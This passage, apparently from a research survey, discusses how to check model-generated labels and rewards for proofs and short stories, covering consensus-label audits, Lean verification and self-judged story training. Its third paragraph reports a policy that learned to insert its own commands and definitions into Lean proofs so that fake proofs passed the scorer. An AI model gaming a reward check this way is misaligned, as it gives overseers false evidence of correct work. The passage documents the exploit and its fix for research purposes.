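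Expert spot checks can provide outside evidence at a manageable cost. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected five verdicts on each proof from three models made by different companies, and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. It then grouped the data by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof. People checked at least 30 proofs in each group, and the researchers discarded the whole group if the models' labels agreed too rarely with the human ones. The final round required 90% agreement.

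Only 18 of the 30 groups passed, even though the models' verdicts had been unanimous, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a label is right. The failures depended on where the proofs came from. In the groups that passed, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labeling all roughly 20,000 examples by hand. A 32-billion-parameter verifier trained on the data reached 82.4% accuracy on 238 human-labeled proofs. The best of three comparison models, all from the families that supplied the labels, reached 74.6%.

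For mathematics, a stronger check is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. A policy can still exploit flaws in the scoring program around Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a scoring program that let a policy add its own commands and definitions to a Lean proof, and the policy learned to submit fake proofs that passed. The researchers added a program that inspects the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80, which effectively suppressed the cheating.

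A separate judge at least doesn't change whenever the policy does. *QED-Nano* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge when training a small model to write proofs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests anchoring scores to a fixed, strong judge or to human labels kept out of training. A fixed judge gives a better warning if it doesn't also supply the reward. But Yang and colleagues' audit suggests that a second model may still share the first one's mistakes, which only people or a formal check can reveal.

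### From proofs to stories

Motwani and colleagues found the gap between checking and producing in short fiction too. They had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs, and used GPT-5.2 to measure quality. The chosen stories were better than single attempts even when the models chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

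They then trained the smaller model, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won against seven others on the same prompt. The judge started with one criterion and received another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. In an earlier test with single criteria, stories kept improving on the criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

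Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In GPT-5.2's comparisons, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the win rate for training on a fixed rubric leveled off between 55% and 65%. Most of that difference came from comparing stories instead of grading them, since comparisons under a fixed rubric reached 69.6%. On medical questions, where the criteria are easier to verify, gradually adding criteria accounted for most of the gain.

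This is good evidence that a model can improve its writing with its own judgments, at least up to a point. But only the criteria changed during training, and people had chosen them in advance, so the result doesn't show that a judge of stories can improve itself as the policy improves.

Other projects let more of the reward change. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, alternate between training the policy and training a model that writes rubrics for a frozen judge to apply. They switch when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers. Switching this way beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the whole reward system during training on writing and roleplay, and attributes the gains to these revisions based on ablations.

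The automatic labels in *DeepSeekMath-V2* will be harder to reproduce for writing. A second check can settle whether a proof is missing a case, and mathematicians will usually agree that a missing case is a fault. A second check can also confirm that a story ends suddenly, but experts may still disagree about whether that hurts the story. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which experts on creative writing agreed only moderately, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.6. If two verdicts are equally common, this means that a pair of experts agrees 80% of the time. Repeated checking by a model would hide this disagreement, because the same model tends to apply the same standards each time.
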